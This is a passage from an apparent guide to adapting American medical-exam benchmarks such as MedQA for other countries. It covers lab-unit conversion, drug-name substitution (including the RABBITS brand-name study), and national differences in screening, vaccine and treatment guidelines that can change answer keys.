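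Scripts that process only the vignette leave the answer options in American units. A question may then describe an HbA1c of 64 mmol/mol and offer targets of 6%, 7%, 8% and 9%. The correct answer stays the same, but the question now partly tests unit conversion. If the script converts one option but not the other three, the option with different units may also attract guesses.

A conversion can also miss the normal range, which some questions print in brackets after a result, as the Royal College does for less common tests. If only the result is converted, a normal creatinine can appear as "106 µmol/L (normal 0.6–1.2)", nearly 90 times the upper limit.

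Converting the American range is not always enough, because laboratories set different ranges for the same test, and even American sources disagree. The American College of Physicians (ACP) gives 9–10.5 mg/dL for calcium in its self-assessment programme, while NBME gives 8.4–10.2, so a calcium of 8.6 is low by ACP's range but normal by NBME's. ACP's limit for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots, is twice NBME's, probably because laboratories express the test in two kinds of unit that differ by a factor of about two. *Big data and reference intervals* describes how such differences lead doctors to interpret the same value differently depending on where the laboratory is.

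The evaluator should note whether each result was low, normal or high in the original question, and check that it falls in the same category under the local range. If it doesn't, changing the number slightly is better than changing the diagnosis. Conversion cannot resolve differences in treatment thresholds between national guidelines.

Language models are a poor source for local reference ranges. *ChatGPT and reference intervals* examined 726,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For 75 tests, the units matched in fewer than 80% of outputs, and some outputs gave "pictogram" instead of "picogram". Newer models are probably better, but local laboratories publish their own ranges anyway.

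### Temperature, weight and dates

Subtracting 32 from a Fahrenheit temperature and multiplying the result by 5/9 gives the temperature in Celsius. The fever threshold that American doctors commonly use, 100.4 °F, is exactly 38.0 °C and should not be converted to 38.1 or "about 38". A difference in temperature is multiplied by 5/9 without subtracting 32, so a rise of 2 °F is a rise of 1.1 °C.

A pound is 0.4536 kg, so the baby of 9 pounds 6 ounces in the question from Jin and colleagues weighs 4,250 g. The baby's large size is a clue to the mother's diabetes, and a weight rounded to 4 kg would no longer be clearly large for a newborn. Drug doses can also depend on weight, so the evaluator should recalculate any dose among the answer options.

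The date 03/04/2026 means 4 March to an American and 3 April to most Europeans. In a question about pregnancy, a 30-day difference in the date of the last menstrual period is enough to change which test is due. Writing out the month removes the ambiguity.

*SurvBench* (2025), which prepares hospital records for research, assigns one standard unit to each measurement and logs how many values it converted. A benchmark needs a similar log that lists the original value, conversion factor and new value for each question, so that a reviewer can check the arithmetic.

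### Experiments on models and units

No one appears to have published an experiment that changes only the units in medical examination questions and compares models' answers. Existing studies show that models make mistakes with units, but they don't measure how much converting a benchmark's units would change the models' scores.

Hussain and Grundy (2025), in *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models*, asked three models what to do about a blood sugar of 25, without giving a unit. GPT-4 assumed mg/dL and gave emergency advice for a dangerously low level. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini assumed mmol/L and gave advice for a dangerously high one, about 450 mg/dL. None asked which unit the patient meant. A single question put to models from 2024 is too little to estimate how often this happens, but it shows why a translator must keep every unit, even one that seems obvious.

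The best numbers come from tests of medical calculation. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) cleaned a benchmark of patient cases that each require a formula, leaving 940 cases. They had a language model sort errors by type, and counted the errors Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, made under several set-ups.

| Set-up | Unit-conversion errors | Arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 204 | 426 |
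| With code to do the arithmetic | 181 | 91 |
| With the correct formula supplied | 107 | 318 |
| With both | 83 | 74 |

Using code removed most of the arithmetic errors but few of the unit errors, while supplying the formula nearly halved the unit errors. This suggests that the model had less trouble multiplying by 88.4 than knowing which unit the formula needed. If so, changing the units is most likely to affect the score on questions that require a formula but don't state it.

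The counts are less reliable than they look. Wang and colleagues compared the sorting model with human experts on 46 questions, but their agreement figures by error type don't include unit conversion. They also classified one model's misreading of µmol/L as mg/dL as an error in extracting values from the text, so some unit errors are missing from the 204. Llama-3.1-8B got only 8% of the cases with equations fully right by step-by-step reasoning, compared with 44% for GPT-4o. The strongest models of 2026 should do much better.

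Models also sometimes convert values that are already in the right unit. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) tested small models that wrote programs for clinical calculations, and found these unnecessary conversions among the remaining errors. The paper warns that mmol/L values and day/month/year dates would create more ways for such errors to occur, but did not test this. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) rewrote clinical measurements in the style of hospital notes, with abbreviated names, different separators and sometimes no unit, but did not convert the values.

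An evaluator who is preparing a local version can run the missing experiment with little extra work. It needs perhaps 300 questions with laboratory values, each in two versions in the same language that differ only in their units, with an answer key that a clinician has confirmed for both. Following a rule in *TrustDABench*, the evaluator should separately analyse the questions in which ignoring the conversion would change the answer, because in the others a model can overlook the unit and still be right.

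Only the questions on which a model changes between right and wrong carry information. Suppose it goes from right to wrong on 14 of the 300 and from wrong to right on 4 (invented figures), a net loss of 3.3 percentage points. If the units made no difference, each of the 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

2 × (C(18,0) + C(18,1) + C(18,2) + C(18,3) + C(18,4)) / 2¹⁸ = 0.031

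where C(18,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 18. A result this uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so the units probably did matter. Running the American version twice shows how often the model changes its answers with no change in the question at all.

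## Drug names, brand names and national approval

Replacing a drug's name with its local equivalent usually leaves the answer to a question unchanged, but substituting a different drug can change it. For example, a British version of an American asthma question should replace "albuterol" with "salbutamol", the British name for the same substance, and keep the answer key. Ventolin is a brand name for one company's product. Some drugs in American questions may not suit another country because its regulator never approved them, its pharmacies do not stock them, or its doctors prefer others. A good dictionary is enough for most generic names, but brand names require a national drug register, and only a local clinician can judge what doctors usually prescribe.

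### Generic names

A generic name refers to the active ingredient, whoever makes the product. The World Health Organization assigns each ingredient an international nonproprietary name (INN), and the United States has its own series, the United States Adopted Names (USAN). The two usually agree, but they differ for some very common drugs. Eight drugs appear in the vignette and options of a sample NBME question about a man with a swollen knee, and only one, glyburide, has a different INN.

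| American name | INN | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Acetaminophen | Paracetamol | Pain and fever |
| Albuterol | Salbutamol | Asthma |
| Meperidine | Pethidine | Severe pain |
| Glyburide | Glibenclamide | Type 2 diabetes |
| Rifampin | Rifampicin | Tuberculosis |
| Methimazole | Thiamazole | Overactive thyroid |
| Cephalexin | Cefalexin | Bacterial infections |

Local drug names sometimes differ from the INN. Canadians use the American name acetaminophen but the European name salbutamol. British doctors say adrenaline, although the INN and the American name are both epinephrine. An evaluator should therefore look up each drug in the target country's register, such as Sweden's, instead of applying the INN list everywhere.

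Some drug names that seem to be synonyms refer to different drugs. British doctors mostly treat an overactive thyroid with carbimazole, which the body converts into methimazole. Replacing "methimazole" with "carbimazole" changes both the drug and its dose, so a clinician has to approve it.

### Brand names and what is in the product

Brand names are rare in MedQA. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched its test questions for brand and generic drug names. In the 378 questions they kept, they replaced 816 generic names with brand names but found only 5 brand names to replace with generic ones. They had removed some questions where a replacement went wrong, so the whole test set may contain a few more brand names. NBME's sample question uses only generic names.

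Patients are more likely than clinicians to see brand names in models' answers. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health advice that models give, compared answers to clinicians with answers to people asking for themselves. Among answers that named the antidepressant sertraline, the brand name Zoloft appeared in 16.5% of those to clinicians and 35.3% of those to patients. For lisdexamfetamine, a drug for attention deficit disorder, the brand name Vyvanse appeared in 67% of answers to clinicians and 85% of answers to patients. The audit made this comparison for only three drugs, but the frequent use of Vyvanse in answers to patients matters abroad because the drug is sold as Elvanse in Britain and Sweden. A benchmark made from American examination questions barely tests whether a model knows the brand names used in other countries.

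The few brand names in a benchmark need care because the same name can stand for different ingredients, as the American Medical Association's *United States Adopted Names naming guidelines* point out. Flomax is a prostate drug in the United States, but an Italian product called Flomax has contained an anti-inflammatory.

The mistake is harder to notice when both products treat the same complaint. Suppose an American question describes a 75-year-old man with an enlarged prostate who can't pass urine after taking Benadryl for hay fever, and asks for the cause. American Benadryl contains diphenhydramine, which can stop the bladder from emptying. British Benadryl allergy products contain cetirizine or acrivastine, which rarely do this. If the British version keeps the brand name, it loses the clue to the answer but still reads naturally. Replacing Benadryl with the best-selling local allergy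 tablet could have the same effect. The translator should identify the American ingredient, then use its generic name or find a local product that contains it.

An evaluator can record the World Health Organization's ATC code for each American drug and search the local register for it. Each seven-character code identifies a substance by what it treats and how it works, so metformin is A10BA02 under any brand. A substance with several uses can have several codes.

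Language models are unreliable at finding a drug's ATC code from its brand name. In *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments*, Chen, Gamble and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o choose the code step by step from lists of options. It found the exact code for 78.4% of Canadian product names but only 39.4% of the brand names from Gallifant and colleagues. Of the Canadian names, 43% contained the generic name or formed part of it, compared with 1.4% of the Gallifant names, so the model was apparently identifying the ingredient from the product name itself in many of the Canadian cases.

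Giving a model a reference text can make it more accurate. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, asked small models whether a list of ingredients matched the name of a traditional Chinese medicine. Half of the 220 lists contained wrong ingredients, and accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. When the researchers gave one model relevant entries from the Chinese pharmacopoeia, its accuracy rose to 82%. An 18% error rate is still too high to use the answers unchecked, so a person should confirm each brand in the register.

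### RABBITS, a test of swapped names

RABBITS, a test by Gallifant and colleagues, measures whether a model still answers a question correctly when a brand name replaces a drug's generic name. A model that recognizes both names should score the same with either, because the patient, the drug and the correct option do not change.

The names came from RxNorm, a drug vocabulary from the US National Library of Medicine, which supplied 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brands. Brands that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform", were removed before a program swapped the names in the questions and options. Two physicians reviewed the results and found errors to expect when automating drug names. The program had turned the combination trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole into "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole", given intravenous drugs the brand names of skin products, and used veterinary brands. It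 had also replaced words such as insulin, calcium and caffeine, which can mean a natural substance rather than a medicine.

Further checks, some by language models, reduced the list to 525 generic names with one brand each. The researchers then repeated the swap, and the physicians removed questions that still made no sense. The final test contains 378 of the initial 1,271 MedQA questions and 348 of 4,180 from MedMCQA, a benchmark taken from Indian medical entrance examinations.

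The next table shows the results for 12 of the 23 models. Losses are in percentage points, and a plus sign marks a gain.

| Model | MedQA, original names | Change with brand names | MedMCQA, original names | Change with brand names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.3% | −2.4 | 91.7% | −2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | −1.9 | 90.5% | −4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.3% | −0.3 | 98.3% | −0.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7% | −2.4 | 86.5% | −6.6 |
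| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.6% | −1.3 | 86.5% | −4.0 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 70.6% | +2.4 | 68.1% | +5.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1% | −2.4 | 78.2% | −11.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.8% | −5.8 | 59.2% | −6.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 75.4% | −1.3 | 77.9% | −6.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 71.4% | −4.0 | 70.4% | −8.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 58.5% | −5.0 | 72.4% | −12.1 |
| Command R+ | 60.3% | −3.7 | 61.5% | −12.4 |

Gallifant and colleagues report an average drop of 4%. When their scores are averaged separately for each benchmark, the drop is 2.4 points on MedQA and 5.4 on MedMCQA, so the effect was smaller on the American questions. The effect is also uncertain for any single model. GPT-4o lost 1.9 points on MedQA, a net loss of seven questions, which a few lucky guesses could produce. The pattern across models is more convincing, since 20 of the 23 lost accuracy on MedQA.

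Some of the scores for commercial models look wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores higher than GPT-4 on both benchmarks, although it is the weaker model, and Gallifant and colleagues don't explain why. The results for the open models are probably more reliable.

Ignorance of the brands does not explain the losses, because the larger models matched brand and generic names with more than 97% accuracy in a separate multiple-choice test. Models can know a fact but fail to use it. *When helpfulness backfires* also found this with the RABBITS drug pairs, where models went along with illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to spot the flaw.

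### Did the models remember the questions?

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models have memorized test questions. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for eight consecutive units of text from each question. By their count, 99.2% of MedQA's test questions and 34.1% of MedMCQA's overlapped with the collection. A model that has seen a question in training may recall the answer without working it out, and changing a drug name could disrupt that recall.

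If memorization made models fragile, we would expect the swap to lower scores more on MedQA than on MedMCQA, but it lowered them less. Gallifant and colleagues argue that the heavier contamination of MedQA likely explains its smaller drop. That is possible if a model recognizes a long question despite one changed word, but then memorization would be protecting the score. They also tested OLMo-1.7-7B, a model trained only on Dolma. Its score fell three points on MedMCQA and did not fall on MedQA, but its MedQA score was 31%, not far above guessing, so it had little room to fall.

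The 99.2% may also be too high. The researchers don't state how many matching runs of text made a question count as contaminated. If one was enough, a question could have been counted because of a stock phrase such as "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis", and MedQA is full of such phrases. The researchers also used Dolma as a stand-in for the internet, but none of the other models is known to have trained on Dolma itself.

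A simpler reason for the larger loss on MedMCQA is that its questions are shorter. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* that most of them ask for a fact without describing a patient. The drug name may then be nearly all the information a model has, whereas a MedQA vignette also gives symptoms and test results.

The best evidence for memorization comes from models with extra training on medical material. A version of Llama-3-8B with this training scored 85% with the original drug names and 70% with brand names, while the ordinary version scored 60% and 53%. The extra training therefore raised the score by 25 points with the original names but only 17 with brand names, which suggests that part of the gain depended on the original wording.

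All these models date from June 2024 or earlier, so their losses don't show how much the models of 2026 would lose. RABBITS also did not test replacing American generic names with INNs, which is the change most localized versions need. An evaluator can measure the effect of this change using paired questions, as with units.

### Reading a drug's class from its name

Generic names contain clues about a drug that brand names lack. According to the AMA's *This is how generic drugs get their names*, a generic name usually ends in a stem that indicates the drug's structure, use or action, and a short prefix distinguishes the drug from others with the same stem. In imatinib, a cancer drug, the stem "-tinib" indicates that it blocks enzymes called tyrosine kinases. A model that has learned these stems can often choose the right class of drug even if it has learned nothing else about the drug.

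In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on invented drug names. They attached real drug-name endings to meaningless beginnings, as in "dimicillin", and asked what the drug was. The options were the definition that matches the ending, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug". The ending alone made models more likely to choose the matching definition, and in this multiple-choice test the effect was stronger in larger models. Telling the models to reason step by step generally made them more cautious.

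The researchers then measured how much the ending contributes to a model's answers about real drugs. They replaced the beginning of the name, the ending or both with nonsense, and recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct definition. The ending's share is

(P(real ending only) − P(neither part real)) / (P(whole real name) − P(neither part real))

As an invented example, suppose the probability is 0.90 with the whole name, 0.70 when only the ending is real, and 0.20 when neither part is. The ending then accounts for 0.50 of the 0.70 difference between 0.20 and 0.90, or 71%. Mo and colleagues calculated the same share for the beginning. They attributed the remainder to the whole name and took it as a sign of knowledge about that particular drug.

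The test covered 653 drugs. The ending of the drug's name dominated the answers for 120 of them (18%) in Olmo 3, a small open model, and for 206 (32%) in Qwen2.5, another small model. On questions about whether the drug treats a given condition, the numbers fell to 80 and 110. For more than half of the drugs, Olmo 3 did not reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), by Olmo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that Olmo's answers depended more on the ending when the drug was rarer in its training data. The link is weak, with a correlation of −0.21 for definitions and close to zero for questions about treatment.

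The ending of a drug's name can mislead a model, as when Olmo 3 described antazoline, an antihistamine, as if it worked like naphazoline, which narrows blood vessels. Such errors matter most in questions that offer several drugs from one class, because the ending can't distinguish them. Mo and colleagues could analyse real drugs only in models whose probabilities are available, and the three they chose have about 7 billion parameters each. The strongest models may contain far more information about individual drugs.

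These findings offer another explanation for the losses in RABBITS, though neither group tested it. When Zestril replaces lisinopril, the question loses the ending "-pril", which marks a class of blood pressure drugs. A model that relied on that ending would do worse even if it had never seen the question.

Replacing American drug names with local ones can remove a clue to what a drug does. Albuterol ends in "-terol", which marks drugs that open the airways, but salbutamol, the name for the same drug in many other countries, does not. If a model scores lower on a localized version, the evaluator should check the questions with new drug names separately before concluding that the model knows less about the target country's medicine.

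### When the keyed drug is not for sale

Renaming a drug does not help if the target country does not have it. The evaluator first checks the national register to see whether the regulator has approved the drug, and records the date of the check because approvals change. A hospital pharmacist can confirm whether the drug is in stock, but neither check shows what doctors would prescribe.

Under NBME's "cover-the-options" rule, a candidate should be able to work out the answer to a good question from the vignette and the lead-in alone. The local clinician should apply the same rule by covering the options and writing down the drug they would give. If that drug is not on the list, the evaluator may have to replace one option or rewrite several.

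An evaluator can treat some drug names as convertible details and replace only the name. Suppose a question describes a woman with methicillin-susceptible *Staphylococcus aureus* in her blood and offers nafcillin (the key), gentamicin, ciprofloxacin and azithromycin. British hospitals give flucloxacillin, which American pharmacies do not sell, instead of nafcillin. Both are penicillins that withstand the enzyme the bacterium uses to break down ordinary penicillin. Flucloxacillin is therefore correct for the same reason as nafcillin, and the other three options stay wrong for the same reasons.

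Replacing nafcillin with flucloxacillin could fail if the question instead asked which side effect to watch for. The correct answer for nafcillin might be kidney inflammation, which American textbooks associate with it. British doctors are more likely to associate flucloxacillin with jaundice, so if both were options, the correct answer could change with the drug.

A drug can also be sold in a country without being the usual choice there. Suppose a question describes an otherwise healthy man with a spreading skin infection without pus, and the options are cephalexin (the correct answer), ciprofloxacin, metronidazole and gentamicin. British pharmacies stock cephalexin as cefalexin, and it is the best of the four, so a British clinician who sees the options will probably approve the answer. Without seeing them, the same clinician would prescribe flucloxacillin, the usual first choice in Britain.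 Replacing cephalexin with flucloxacillin makes the question test British practice. The options should not include both drugs, because a model might choose cephalexin for a defensible reason and be marked wrong.

### When the local drug is missing from the options

Many German and Spanish doctors routinely prescribe the painkiller metamizole. The American regulator withdrew it in 1977 because in rare cases it causes agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. It is not on the market in Britain or Sweden either, so a single "European" version of a question about pain would be wrong in some European countries.

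Suppose a question asks how to treat pain in a 70-year-old man with kidney disease and a previous bleeding ulcer, the day after an operation. The options are acetaminophen (the correct answer), ibuprofen, naproxen and ketorolac. The last three belong to a class of painkillers that can damage the kidneys and cause bleeding. A German clinician who answers without seeing the options may well write metamizole.

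Renaming acetaminophen as paracetamol leaves the question with a defensible answer, but the options omit metamizole, the drug many German doctors would consider first. Adding metamizole as a fifth option is worse, because two answers are then defensible. The evaluator could replace acetaminophen with metamizole if the clinician agrees that it suits this patient. The evaluator could also offer both drugs and add to the vignette that the man once had agranulocytosis after taking metamizole. Paracetamol is then clearly better, and the question tests something a doctor in Germany has to know.

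The clinician should also check the wrong options. An American drug that no local doctor has heard of is easy to rule out, so a question with four options may in effect have only three. Replacing it with a local drug restores the difficulty, as long as the new drug is also wrong for the patient in the question.

Replacing a drug in the patient's history can also give a question a second correct answer. Suppose a woman takes methimazole for her thyroid and acetaminophen for headaches, and now has a fever, a sore throat and almost no white blood cells. The question asks which drug is responsible, and the correct answer is methimazole. If a German version replaces acetaminophen with metamizole because German patients often take it, either drug could have caused the illness.

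## Screening ages, vaccines and treatment thresholds

Some answers are correct only because an American body recommends them. These questions give a patient's age and risk factors and ask what the doctor should do next. Other countries may have different recommendations, and the American one may change after the question is written.

### From a recommendation to an answer key

Most American screening questions rely on the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of 16 volunteers that grades preventive services for people without symptoms. An A or B means doctors should offer the service to everyone in the relevant group, a C means they should offer it to selected patients, and a D means they should not offer it. According to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Pink ribbons won’t keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026), federal law makes most private insurers cover A and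 B services free of charge, so the grades also influence which tests Americans get.

USPSTF's *Colorectal Cancer* (2021) grades bowel cancer screening A for ages 50 to 75, B for 45 to 49 and C for 76 to 85. The grades apply only to people without symptoms who have never had bowel cancer, precancerous polyps or inflammatory bowel disease, and who have no inherited disorder that greatly raises the risk. To write a vignette, a question writer picks an age in one of these ranges and rules out the exceptions, which is one reason vignettes mention that a patient has no family history of cancer. Ages 76 to 85 make poor questions because the right choice depends on the patient's health and wishes.

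MedQA's question about the 67-year-old smoker also depends on American screening rules, though none of its details looks American. The Task Force recommends one ultrasound scan for men aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked, to look for an aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. The vignette gives the patient's age, sex and smoking history. It also mentions a normal colonoscopy four years earlier, so another isn't due yet under the American ten-year interval.

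Other answer keys come from the vaccination schedule of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, or from the guidelines of a specialty society such as the American Heart Association. The vignette gives a child's age and previous doses, or a patient's blood pressure and risk score.

### Five screening rules in three countries

The next table gives the main rules for people without symptoms. The American starting ages for bowel and breast cancer screening were current in October 2026. The other entries describe the rules at the end of 2025, so an evaluator should check them with the issuing body before using them.

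| Screening for | United States | England | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 45–75: stool test every year, colonoscopy every 10 years, or another approved test | 50–74: home stool test every 2 years | From 40: stool test every year |
| Breast cancer | 40–74: mammogram every 2 years | 50–70: mammogram every 3 years | From 40: mammogram every 2 years |
| Cervical cancer | 21–65: smear every 3 years, or from 30 an HPV test every 5 years | 25–64: HPV test every 5 years | From 20: smear every 2 years (in some areas, an HPV test every 5 years from 30) |
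| Lung cancer | 50–80, at least 20 pack-years, still smoking or stopped within 15 years: CT scan every year | 55–74, current and former smokers at high calculated risk: CT scan (programme still expanding) | From 40, smokers and non-smokers: chest X-ray every year |
| Aortic aneurysm | Men of 65–75 who have ever smoked: one ultrasound | All men at 65: one ultrasound | No national programme |

(HPV is the virus that causes most cervical cancer. A pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for a year.)

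An English doctor might also choose the ultrasound for the 67-year-old smoker, but for a different reason. England invites every man for the scan at 65, whether or not he has smoked, and a man who missed it can ask for it later. A version of the question for England should therefore say that the patient has never had the scan. Japan has no national rule that supports the answer key, so a clinician would have to judge whether any option is clearly best.

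The table also shows that many screening questions need no change. For example, all three countries screen 60-year-olds for bowel cancer. The answer can differ only when the rules differ for the patient's age or history. The United States and England differ at ages 45–49 and 75 for bowel cancer, 40–49 and 71–74 for breast cancer, and 21–24 and 65 for cervical cancer. An evaluator can search the benchmark for these ages in a few minutes, but the search will miss questions about screening intervals. For instance, a 55-year-old who had a normal mammogram two years ago is due for another in the United States but has a year to wait in England.

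### A 46-year-old asks about bowel screening

In an invented question, a healthy 46-year-old woman asks her doctor about screening for bowel cancer. She has no symptoms, no family history of the disease and no previous tests. The options are a stool test now, a stool test from age 50, a stool test only if she develops symptoms, and a blood test for a tumour marker now.

In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended starting colorectal cancer screening at 50. It lowered the age to 45 in May 2021, after the release of MedQA. The American Cancer Society, a large charity that issues its own guidelines, had already moved to 45 in 2018 (AAFP, *Task Force Lowers Recommended Age to Start CRC Screening*), and it kept that age when it updated its guideline in May 2026 (American Cancer Society, 2026).

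| Rule | Correct option for the 46-year-old |
|---|---|
| USPSTF, 2016 to May 2021 | Stool test from 50 |
| American Cancer Society, since 2018 | Stool test now |
| USPSTF, since May 2021 | Stool test now |
| England | Stool test from 50 |
| Japan | Stool test now (she has been eligible since 40) |

When MedQA appeared in 2020, this question already had two defensible American answers. USPSTF mentions a third position, from the US Multi-Society Task Force, which recommended starting screening at 45 for Black adults and at 50 for everyone else. Under that recommendation, the correct answer could have depended on the patient's race.

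An old answer key that starts screening at 50 is now wrong in the United States but right in England. An English clinician who is asked whether the same option would be best for a local patient will say yes and approve the question, so the English version is sound only by coincidence. If the evaluator also runs the American original for comparison, a model that gives the current American answer will be marked wrong. The clinician's note on whether the American key is still right prevents this mistake.

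The correct answer also depends on how the options are worded. "Colonoscopy now" would be correct in the United States, where colonoscopy is one of several approved tests. In Japan the age would be right, but the national programme uses a different test. In England both the age and the test would be wrong. If the woman were 52, "stool test now" would be correct in all three countries, but the question would no longer test knowledge of the starting age.

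### Keys that have gone out of date

The Task Force has changed two other rules in the table since MedQA's release. In 2021 it lowered the starting age for lung screening from 55 to 50 and the required smoking history from 30 pack-years to 20. A 52-year-old smoker with 25 pack-years would now qualify but would not have when MedQA was released. In 2024 the Task Force lowered the starting age for routine mammograms from 50 to 40.

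The MedBullets questions date from 2022 and 2023, after the changes to bowel and lung cancer screening but before the change to breast cancer screening. An evaluator who combines MedBullets with MedQA may therefore have two questions on the same rule with contradictory answer keys, and a model can't get both right unless it has memorized the answers.

New guidelines can also make an option marked wrong defensible. In November 2026 the American Cancer Society recommended prostate screening every two years for average-risk men from 50 to 69, once they know its benefits and harms, according to HealthDay's *Guidelines Updated for Prostate Cancer Screening* (2026). MedQA counts a prostate test as a wrong answer for the 67-year-old smoker. The Task Force's 2018 recommendation leaves the test up to the patient and his doctor at that age, so the ultrasound is still the better answer by its grades.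 But a model that chose the prostate test could now cite a major American guideline, unless the man had recently been tested.

No one appears to have measured how quickly the answer keys in MedQA go out of date. The nearest evidence comes from *BMJ Best Practice*, a British reference work for doctors with an American edition. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) compared the American edition of December 2025 with that of September 2026. Of the 283 topics with revisions, 140 contained substantive clinical changes. Each topic contains many recommendations, and a language model decided which changes were substantive, so the result doesn't mean that half of all medical answers changed. Still, that many changes in nine months is a good reason to put a date on every answer key.

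American screening rules have changed less than usual since early 2025, for political reasons. The Task Force normally meets three times a year, but the government cancelled or postponed its meetings after March 2025. KSL reported in *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee* that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed eight new members, half the panel, in September 2026. The panel met again on 19 and 20 November and considered drafts by the previous members, including one on cervical screening, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). The American cervical entry in the table, which dates from 2018, is therefore the most likely to change soon.

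### Blood pressure and cholesterol

Treatment thresholds cause the same problem as screening ages. Bergamaschi and colleagues give the example of a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure, which American doctors call stage 1 hypertension (130–139 over 80–89). His risk of heart disease or stroke in the next ten years is 8.4%. The old American guideline recommended starting a drug straight away only if that risk was at least 10%, so the correct answer was to change his diet and exercise habits. The 2025 guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so the correct answer is now to make those changes and start a drug.

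In England, a man with a clinic blood pressure of 134/84 does not have hypertension. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes the national guidelines, sets the diagnostic threshold at 140/90 in the clinic, as do Japanese guidelines. An English doctor would advise him on diet and exercise, so the outdated American answer key is again correct for England.

A patient's ten-year risk score can depend on the calculator used. The 2025 American guideline also introduced a new calculator, PREVENT, and the old one put this man's risk at 8.1%. English doctors use a third, QRISK3. A vignette that gives only "a ten-year risk of 8%" doesn't identify the calculator, and an English version that treats the number as a QRISK3 score may describe a different patient. The evaluator should calculate the local score from the man's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other details,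 adding any that the vignette leaves out.

The other example from Bergamaschi and colleagues concerns statins, which lower cholesterol. American guidelines recommend one for everybody aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, whatever their calculated risk. NICE recommends calculating the risk first and routinely offering a statin at 10% or more. For a 46-year-old woman with diabetes and a QRISK3 score of 4.5%, the correct answer is therefore to start a statin under the American guidelines but not under NICE's. Many questions of this type can be adapted by changing only the answer key, because "no drug for now" is a natural wrong option and so is probably already listed.

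### Vaccine questions with more than one American answer

Until 2025, a question about a child's vaccinations usually had one correct answer under American guidance. The CDC published a schedule on the advice of a committee of outside experts, and the main medical societies largely agreed with it. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed the whole committee. *RFK, Jr. is turning his attention to another vital health advisory group* (Kovac, 2026) describes an overhaul that brought in people sceptical of vaccination.

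Federal and professional advice then diverged. In December 2025 the CDC stopped recommending a birth dose of hepatitis B vaccine for all babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus, and left the decision to parents and their doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main society of American pediatricians, continued to recommend the dose. In January 2026 the CDC shortened its list of vaccines recommended for all children, and the AAP published its own schedule, which kept the vaccines the CDC had removed. The AAP has also challenged federal vaccine changes in court, so a copied schedule may be out of date a month later.

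A question might ask what a healthy newborn should receive before going home if the mother has tested negative for hepatitis B. When MedQA appeared, "hepatitis B vaccine" was the correct answer because both the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) recommended it. By the end of 2025, the AAP still recommended the dose for every such baby, but the CDC no longer did. The question would have a single answer if it asked which vaccine the AAP recommends and gave the date of the schedule. Otherwise, it should be left out of any score presented as a measure of knowledge of American practice.

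An evaluator in England or Japan has less trouble with this question, because neither country gives the vaccine at birth to low-risk babies. The first dose comes at eight weeks in England and at two months in Japan. The correct answer therefore depended on the country long before the American dispute.

National differences can also disappear. American children have had a routine chickenpox vaccine since the 1990s, but England added one only in January 2026. A reviewer who marked a chickenpox question as country-dependent in 2025 would have to recheck it.

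### Shared evidence and different rules

Bui and colleagues argue that social and economic conditions and subjective preferences influence guidelines along with the evidence, and they use the American and German osteoporosis calculators as an example. They are answering the objection that guidelines should agree because doctors everywhere can read the same trials. If that were so, a difference between two countries would usually mean that one of them was behind, and keeping the American answer key would do little harm.

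The example answers only part of the objection, by showing that experts with access to the same studies can choose different tools. But Bui and colleagues call the differences "not fundamental", and they describe no patient whom an American doctor would treat and a German doctor would not. A woman who has already broken a hip would almost certainly qualify for treatment in both countries. The answer can differ only for someone close to the threshold, such as the woman with two falls in the invented question.

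Bowel screening is better evidence against the objection, because the recommended action does differ. The USPSTF relies on trials to recommend screening from age 50, and considers the benefit substantial. For ages 45 to 49, it relies more on computer models and on the recent rise of bowel cancer in younger adults, and rates the benefit as moderate. The disease is much rarer at that age, with 20 new cases a year per 100,000 Americans in their forties, compared with 48 in their fifties. A country with too few colonoscopists could accept all of this and still start at 50. England lowered its starting age from 60 in steps between 2021 and 2025.

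National guidelines based on the same evidence therefore agree about most patients but differ on those for whom the benefit is small or uncertain. Examination questions about a rule are likely to describe those patients. For example, a question about a 46-year-old tests whether the candidate knows the new starting age, while one about a 60-year-old does not. The correct answer may well depend on the country more often in examination questions on screening than for the patients in a doctor's waiting room.

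### Which country's rules models follow

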